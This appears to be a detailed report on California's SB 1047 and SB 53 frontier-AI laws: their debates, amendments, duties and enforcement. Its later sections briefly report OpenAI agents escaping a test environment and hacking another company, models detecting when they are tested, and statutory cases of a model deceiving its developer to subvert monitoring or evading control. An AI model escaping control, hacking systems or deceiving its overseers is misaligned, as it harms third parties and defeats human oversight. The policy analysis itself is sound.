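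Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cybersecurity might be possible in as little as one to three years. In April 2026, 20 months later, the company restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own across major operating systems, according to CSIS. Anthropic was right that AI could become capable of doing damage in cybersecurity, but this capability is still far short of an attack that causes mass casualties.

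In their August 19 letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo called instead for federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Such rules could help whether or not an attacker used AI, but they would do little about cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

### Open-weight models

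Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the law held them liable for other people's misuse, and that this would hurt smaller companies that depended on those models. She cited a July 2024 report from a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them yet. She and Eshoo added that a California law could not stop a developer in another state from posting a model online, where Californians could download it.

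Lofgren also warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug". Gandhi replied that the shutdown duty covered only models within the original developer's control. Companies that run models on their own servers can already cut off their customers, so the bill would have added little to that risk.

Gandhi's reply on liability was less complete. He pointed out that a company would take over responsibility for an open model if it heavily fine-tuned it. But the original developer's duty of reasonable care still covered other copies, even those it no longer controlled. For a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private. Lofgren saw that as harmful to competition and research, while people who think some models are too dangerous to release would see it as a benefit. The federal report supported her view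 of the models available in 2024, but it left open what to do about more capable ones.

### Misuse by customers

The eight members of Congress argued that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

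The final bill required reasonable care rather than complete control, a change the legislature made at about the time the members sent their letter. Criminal law punishes the attacker but gives the company that trained the model little reason to make an attack harder. When a model acts without human direction, there may be nobody to prosecute. Anthropic thought developers could do a great deal to prevent misuse, and it considered the link between a company's liability and the quality of its safety protocol one of the bill's main benefits.

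The members' concern about privacy is harder to dismiss. Companies can catch misuse by monitoring what customers type, and a legal duty to prevent catastrophes would encourage them to monitor more. The bill did not say how to balance that duty against customers' privacy.

### Whether to leave the matter to Congress

OpenAI mainly objected that frontier AI raises national security questions, which the federal government should handle. It argued that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener responded that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed Board of Frontier Models but objected to the state being in charge of them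 and said little about their content.

OpenAI listed three federal bills that it supported. By its description, one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, another gave researchers access to AI resources, and the third funded AI education. None would have required developers to take precautions against a catastrophe, so they were not substitutes for SB 1047.

Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but they thought AI was different because it had national and international effects. Gandhi answered that Congress could override California at any time by passing its own law. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place for such rules, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

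On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, 2024). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation soon asked the members who had opposed the bill to lead on a federal version of the parts they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Two years later, the United States still had no comprehensive AI law, so the prediction that Congress would act was wrong, though the argument about expertise may still be sound.

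### Startups and companies leaving California

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because many had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing power for training a single model, and few startups would spend everything they raised on that. The firm also counted three existing models, including GPT-4, as exceeding the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm's complaint that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning was sounder, and the August amendments addressed it, though clumsily.

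Lofgren and OpenAI warned that companies or engineers would leave the state. Lofgren cited Meta, which had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of regulation there, though withholding a product from a market is different from moving offices. Bengio and colleagues replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that large companies would not abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, saying that the bill's text required no connection with California and that courts presume state laws don't apply outside the state, so a developer could avoid the law by moving.

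Even if the firm was right about the law, the threat depended on the cost of complying. Anthropic, which expected the bill to cover it, called the burden "feasible". Nobody offered good evidence that complying would cost enough to drive away a company that could spend $100 million on computing for one model.

### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. He expressed concern about innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading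 AI companies, but he did not mention open-weight models or the threat that companies would leave.

Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions and whether it handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

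The point about small models is correct, but it supports a broader law. SB 1047 lacked the lower compute threshold that Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological data. Adding one would have covered the most obvious kind of small, specialized and dangerous model. The state could also have copied the European Union's power to designate models below its compute threshold. Either change would have brought smaller companies under the law, which many of the bill's opponents wanted to avoid.

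The complaint about use supports a different law, one that regulates AI in settings such as hospitals or hiring. That approach suits discrimination and bad medical decisions, where the harm depends on what the system is used for, better than it suits the harms SB 1047 targeted. Someone could get help with a biological weapon from the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use to write emails, and a model could escape its developer's control before anyone deploys it. The bill's duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to assess each basic function separately.

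Newsom's argument about false security could support having no law only if people would be less careful under a partial law than under none, and he gave no evidence that they would be. Most safety rules leave something out, and the usual remedy is to extend them. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

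Newsom also argued that rules should be based on evidence about how AI was developing and should keep pace with the technology. That was reasonable, and he convened a group of experts to study the question. But the bill already allowed a state agency to change its compute thresholds starting in 2027, which he did not discuss.

### Whether SB 53 meets the same objection

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept SB 1047's compute threshold for new models. It dropped the $100 million condition but gave lighter duties to developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that those developers have to publish only a less detailed transparency report. A small company with a dangerous model can therefore avoid most of SB 53's requirements, or all of them if it used less compute than the threshold. The duties also do not depend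 on whether anyone uses the model in a hospital or to handle sensitive data.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 53, argued in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that small companies could also develop risky models and that SB 53 was wrong to concentrate on large ones. Newsom had said almost exactly the same about SB 1047.

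SB 53 is also harder to update in one respect, because only the legislature can change its compute threshold.

The biggest change from SB 1047 was in the burden on developers. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, mandatory audits or general duty of reasonable care. Newsom had objected to "stringent standards" for large models, and SB 53's are much lighter. This makes his two decisions easier to reconcile, but it suggests that SB 1047's strictness mattered more to him than its size threshold.

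### Judgments in 2026

The argument resumed after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked people from both sides whether the veto had been a mistake. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," said Wiener, who was then running for Congress. He believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake and said that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before planning a response.

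Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that it would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. That estimate seems too high for the safety protocols, because fines for most violations of SB 1047 would have started on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. It is more plausible for audits, which SB 53 does not require. But the first annual audits would have been due during 2026, so an auditor might not have examined OpenAI before the hack.

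Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and wanted an AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Most other members who signed the 2024 letter declined to comment or did not respond. Newsom's office defended his record by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

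The hack weakened the claim that loss of control was science fiction. It did not show that the veto allowed the hack, because SB 1047's audits and duty of care might not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests. After the hack, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called on California to strengthen SB 53.

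## From the veto to SB 53, October 2024 to September 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise California on guardrails for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report on June 17. Three weeks later, Wiener rewrote the previously modest SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. An Assembly committee made the bill stricter in July, but amendments in September undid much of that.

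### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered principles for the state to follow but took no position on any particular bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify": the state should draw on developers' expertise, since they know more about their models than anyone else, but someone independent should be able to check their claims. Bengio and Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, were among the draft's expert reviewers.

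Newsom had wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. Bommasani and colleagues replied that such evidence need not come from harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage, and that simulations, adversarial tests and history can give similar warnings about AI. They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Models could often tell when they were being tested, so the tests might underestimate the danger. Experts still disagreed about whether severe harm was months or decades away.

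The report's main historical example was tobacco. In the 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the companies told the public the science was uncertain and lobbied against strong warning labels. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state ones. Much of the companies' evidence came out only through lawsuits, which led to a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Another example was ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that independent assessments could have given governments better evidence for making policy.

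The California Report on Frontier AI Policy used the early internet to argue for acting soon. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected computers within a day. Researchers had long known about weaknesses like those it exploited, but policymakers responded to individual incidents and left the insecure design in place. By the time the internet became a commercial network, the flaws were very hard to remove.

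Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison is also limited because tobacco companies knew about the harm and hid it, whereas AI developers publish warnings about their models and do not fully understand the dangers themselves. Disclosure rules can reveal what a company knows, but not dangers it has never investigated. The report made much the same point in explaining why transparency also requires outside evaluators.

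### What the report recommended

The report cited a 2024 index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing how their models affected society. Bommasani and colleagues generally preferred publication to private reports to the state, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. They thought companies could instead give sensitive commercial information to the government, provided it kept the information secure.

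The report argued that outside evaluators are more numerous, more diverse and more independent than a company's own staff. But many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report recommended a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who do such research in good faith. The July and September versions of SB 53 did not include one.

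The report suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy. It also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It noted that similar systems in other fields collect reports of near misses as well as accidents.

### SB 53 before and after July 2025

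Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and with CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, after three unanimous committee votes, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The bill did not yet require developers to publish anything about safety.

SB 53 gained its transparency requirements on July 8, 2025. In a statement the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener said the bill would turn developers' voluntary safety commitments into law. Developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish their safety protocols, a report on each new model, and their assessments of the risks from internal use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney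 General within 15 days. Wiener called the bill "a work in progress", and he wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions, according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press.

This version did not require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that requirement at a hearing on July 16, with Wiener's agreement. The committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), argued that letting developers assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams. It also noted that New York's legislature had just passed a bill with mandatory audits. Commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were few qualified AI auditors and no agreed standards, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030, hoping that guaranteed future business would help an auditing industry develop. Auditors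 would have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough for them to judge this.

The committee made several other additions:

- Developers had to say what level of dangerous capability would trigger extra precautions, and to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached it.
- They had to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to do so.
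- They had to alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- The number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50. Bauer-Kahan had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 "seems like a lot". His communications director, Erik Mebust, later said that "we had to pick a number."

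The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its proposal for transparency rules. It justified the limit by quoting the working group's advice to use compute only as an "initial filter". But the group's report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, giving China's DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with influential models.

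### What changed in September

The bill next went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on August 27 that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry. The committee released the bill on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A much larger set of changes followed on September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill again on September 11, wrote that these changes narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

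| Provision | July 8 text | After the July committee amendments | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any with a model above 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeded $100 million | Full duties above $500 million in revenue, lighter duties below |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
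| Shutdown capability | Not mentioned | Developer discloses whether it has one | Not mentioned |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

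The September text also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), possibly in part because of cost. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the Attorney General's Department of Justice expected its work under the bill to cost about $2 million a year and said it could not absorb this.

The audits would not have started until 2030, so dropping them had no immediate effect on developers. But it removed a reason for firms to train auditors and develop standards, which was why the committee had put the requirement into law so early.

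The narrower definition of a critical safety incident mattered sooner. In July, the bill covered any loss of control that damaged property and any theft of a model's weights. The September text required death or bodily injury in both cases. It covered a model's deception of its developer only if the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even when nobody has been hurt, because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. A report made only after someone is injured may come too late to help.

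The earlier $10 million penalty had applied only to the worst repeat violations, although news coverage described the change to $1 million as a tenfold cut in penalties.

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in September |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no danger to life | $10,000, after 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing, with no danger to life | $100,000 | $1 million |
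| Unknowing, with danger to life | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger to life, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger to life, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine for a company that deliberately withheld a safety report therefore rose tenfold when the omission put nobody in danger. The amount still had to reflect the violation's severity. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million. They asked unsuccessfully for at least 60 days to correct violations.

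Two other changes made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol, and the September text also required them to comply with it. The lighter set of duties also applied to smaller companies that the July committee had exempted. A developer with $50 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would have had no duties under the committee's version, but under the September version it had to report incidents, publish basic information about its models and follow the whistleblower rules. However, a developer with $300 million in revenue no longer had to publish a safety plan.

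### Who asked for the changes

Mebust, of Wiener's office, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the talks. He also said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee gave the outlet letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communication with Wiener's staff.

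Between September 2 and September 5, SB 53 lost its whistleblower protections for contractors, board members and most ordinary employees. Gandhi, whose organization co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. He said the sponsors took those concerns seriously and wanted a balance.

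### Company positions and the final votes

Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it said the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic's support was partly self-interested, because the bill would require relatively little change from Anthropic and bind its rivals to similar practices, but its argument about competition could still be right.

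OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The September text partly met this request by letting OES accept federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's. Google took no public position. Meta started a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to resist AI regulation.

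Organized opposition to SB 53 was much smaller than opposition to SB 1047 had been in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations against SB 1047, while the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight business groups against SB 53. Labor unions, the University of California and the California Democratic Party supported SB 53. At the September 11 hearing, Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that a serious accident would provoke a much harsher reaction, and called his bill "very light touch".

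The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 57 votes to 7, a wider margin than SB 1047's. The Senate, which had supported the bill unanimously in May, agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. In his signing statement, he said California was protecting its residents while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

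### Whether the legislature traded away too much

The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reflected a common view of the law. Some early supporters were disappointed too. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law.

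The same outlet reported that late amendments had removed liability provisions, which is true of SB 53 only if "liability" means fines. Neither the July nor the September text contained SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or made developers newly liable for harm. Wiener had dropped both provisions before the September negotiations began. The outlet also divided the $1 million maximum fine by 50 deaths to get "$20,000 per life", but the fine is for breaking the law's rules, not for causing deaths.

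It made a more important error about whistleblowers, reporting that employees are protected only if someone has been hurt or they correctly predict a catastrophe. By the committee's account, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaking the law's disclosure rules. The protection applies even if nobody has been hurt and the employee turns out to be wrong. Critics were correct that too few people qualify. An engineer outside the safety team who notices such a danger has no protection under SB 53, though older state law protects employees who report violations of law. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that covering contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more, which is not the firm recommendation the outlet claimed they had made.

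The final law puts more weight on trust than on verification, the two parts of the working group's principle. Developers can remove trade secrets from their published plans if they explain why, and SB 53 gives the state no power to see what they removed. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full version. The final law also omits mandatory audits, so outsiders have few ways to check whether a company is following its plan unless an employee comes forward.

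Woodside defended the law as "evidence-generating policy," arguing that nobody knows yet which harms AI will cause, so the state should first collect the information it needs to write better rules. This is a good argument for the published plans and model reports, but a weaker one for incident reporting, because the September amendments excluded most of the near misses from which regulators in other fields learn. That became a practical problem in July 2026, when state officials said that OpenAI's hacking incident fell below the reporting threshold.

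## What SB 53 requires of frontier developers

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to write and publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but does not specify how safe a model has to be. The state can fine a company that breaks its plan. Developers also have to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, and they may not punish certain employees for raising concerns.

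The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, sets a maximum fine of $1 million. Some summaries of SB 53 describe earlier drafts. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark Laws for AI Transparency*, for example, gives a maximum of $10 million.

### Which companies have to comply

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue unrelated to AI counts toward the total.

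Suppose two independent companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and release it to the public. Company A had $400 million in revenue last year, and Company B had $600 million.

| Duty | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
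| Send OES summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and its own compliance |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

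Company A would become a large frontier developer if a conglomerate with $2 billion in revenue bought it. It would also become one in January if its own revenue passed $500 million this year.

Company A has to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers (last row of the table). The Attorney General may still be able to pursue Company A under other laws, because SB 53 leaves their remedies in place. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

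Outsiders also cannot easily tell which companies are covered, because SB 53 does not make companies disclose how much compute they used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its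 developer or user.

Under SB 53, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably lead to harm on the scale set in the law's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes this definition look much broader than it is, because it presents the size of the harm and the model's conduct as alternatives when the law requires both.

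SB 53 excludes several things from the definition:

- risks from information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model)
- risks from lawful activity of the federal government
- risks from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm
- losses in the value of a company's shares, which do not count as property damage

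The single-incident condition may exclude more than the legislature intended. The Institute for Law & AI points out that one model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, each of which might be too small to count. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the exclusion for federal activity, noting that atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health.

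### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer has to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The document must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
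- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
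- making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The company chooses the content under each heading. For instance, it must set capability thresholds, but it decides what they are and what happens when a model crosses one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

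SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which gives the framework legal force. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If it then releases a model without those tests, it has violated SB 53, even though no law requires the tests themselves. If it had promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", the Attorney General would have a much weaker case.

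The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. When it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 does not define "material modification", and it does not require the company to get the state's approval or notify the public in advance. Company B could therefore drop the promise about biologists, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

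### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give:

- the company's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

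A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put this information in a system card or model card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers, or use it internally for months, without publishing a report.

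### Risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to OES in writing. The committee considered this important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

The reporting requirement covers only assessments that the company has carried out, so a company that does fewer will have less to send. The framework must describe the company's approach to assessing internal risk, but SB 53 does not specify how often to assess it or what tests to use.

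The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents, and OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them. Companies submit the summaries and their incident reports through a secure portal linked from the web page of OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

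### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. SB 53 lists four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone is killed or injured as a result.
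4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Weight theft or loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured, but not if it only damages property. For example, a developer would not have to report an escaped model that destroyed another company's records unless the damage amounted to a materialized catastrophic risk. The text does not make clear whether the harm itself must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, or whether a smaller harm is enough if the risk was that large. Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's hacking incident tested these limits in July 2026.

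The developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but SB 53 lets it file an amended report later.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority does not have to be OES, but the committee reads the law as still requiring a report to OES within 15 days. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 24-hour rule will usually apply only after some harm has occurred and more is imminent, because most critical safety incidents involve harm by definition. A developer that discovers a grave danger before any incident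 occurs does not have to report it.

Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from public records requests. OES and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

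### False statements and redactions

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from materially misleading people about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The ban could apply to statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, such as a blog post or an executive's interview. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

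Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The trade groups wanted SB 53 to exempt confidential information from disclosure altogether, so that companies would not have to justify redactions. The unredacted version would probably matter most if the Attorney General sued and asked a court to order the company to produce it.

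### Enforcement

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that does not comply with the law
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a company that releases three models without the tests it promised might have committed one violation or three. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

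Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Customers, competitors and victims of an AI disaster cannot sue under SB 53 over the duties described so far, though the law does not take away claims they have under other laws. Employees, however, can sue over retaliation, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains.

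SB 53 does not authorize any official to order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is right unless the company's framework promises to do so. The group adds that the Attorney General has to rely on news reports, employee tips and suspicion to learn of violations.

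### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company that thinks only about penalties has reason to promise as little as it can, because it can be penalized for breaking a specific promise and a vague one is hard to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

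This probably goes a little too far. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General could argue that a statement of indifference contains no protocols. But the committee's phrase "whether and how" suggests the legislature expected to tolerate much inaction. A company could also meet the definition with protocols that require very little.

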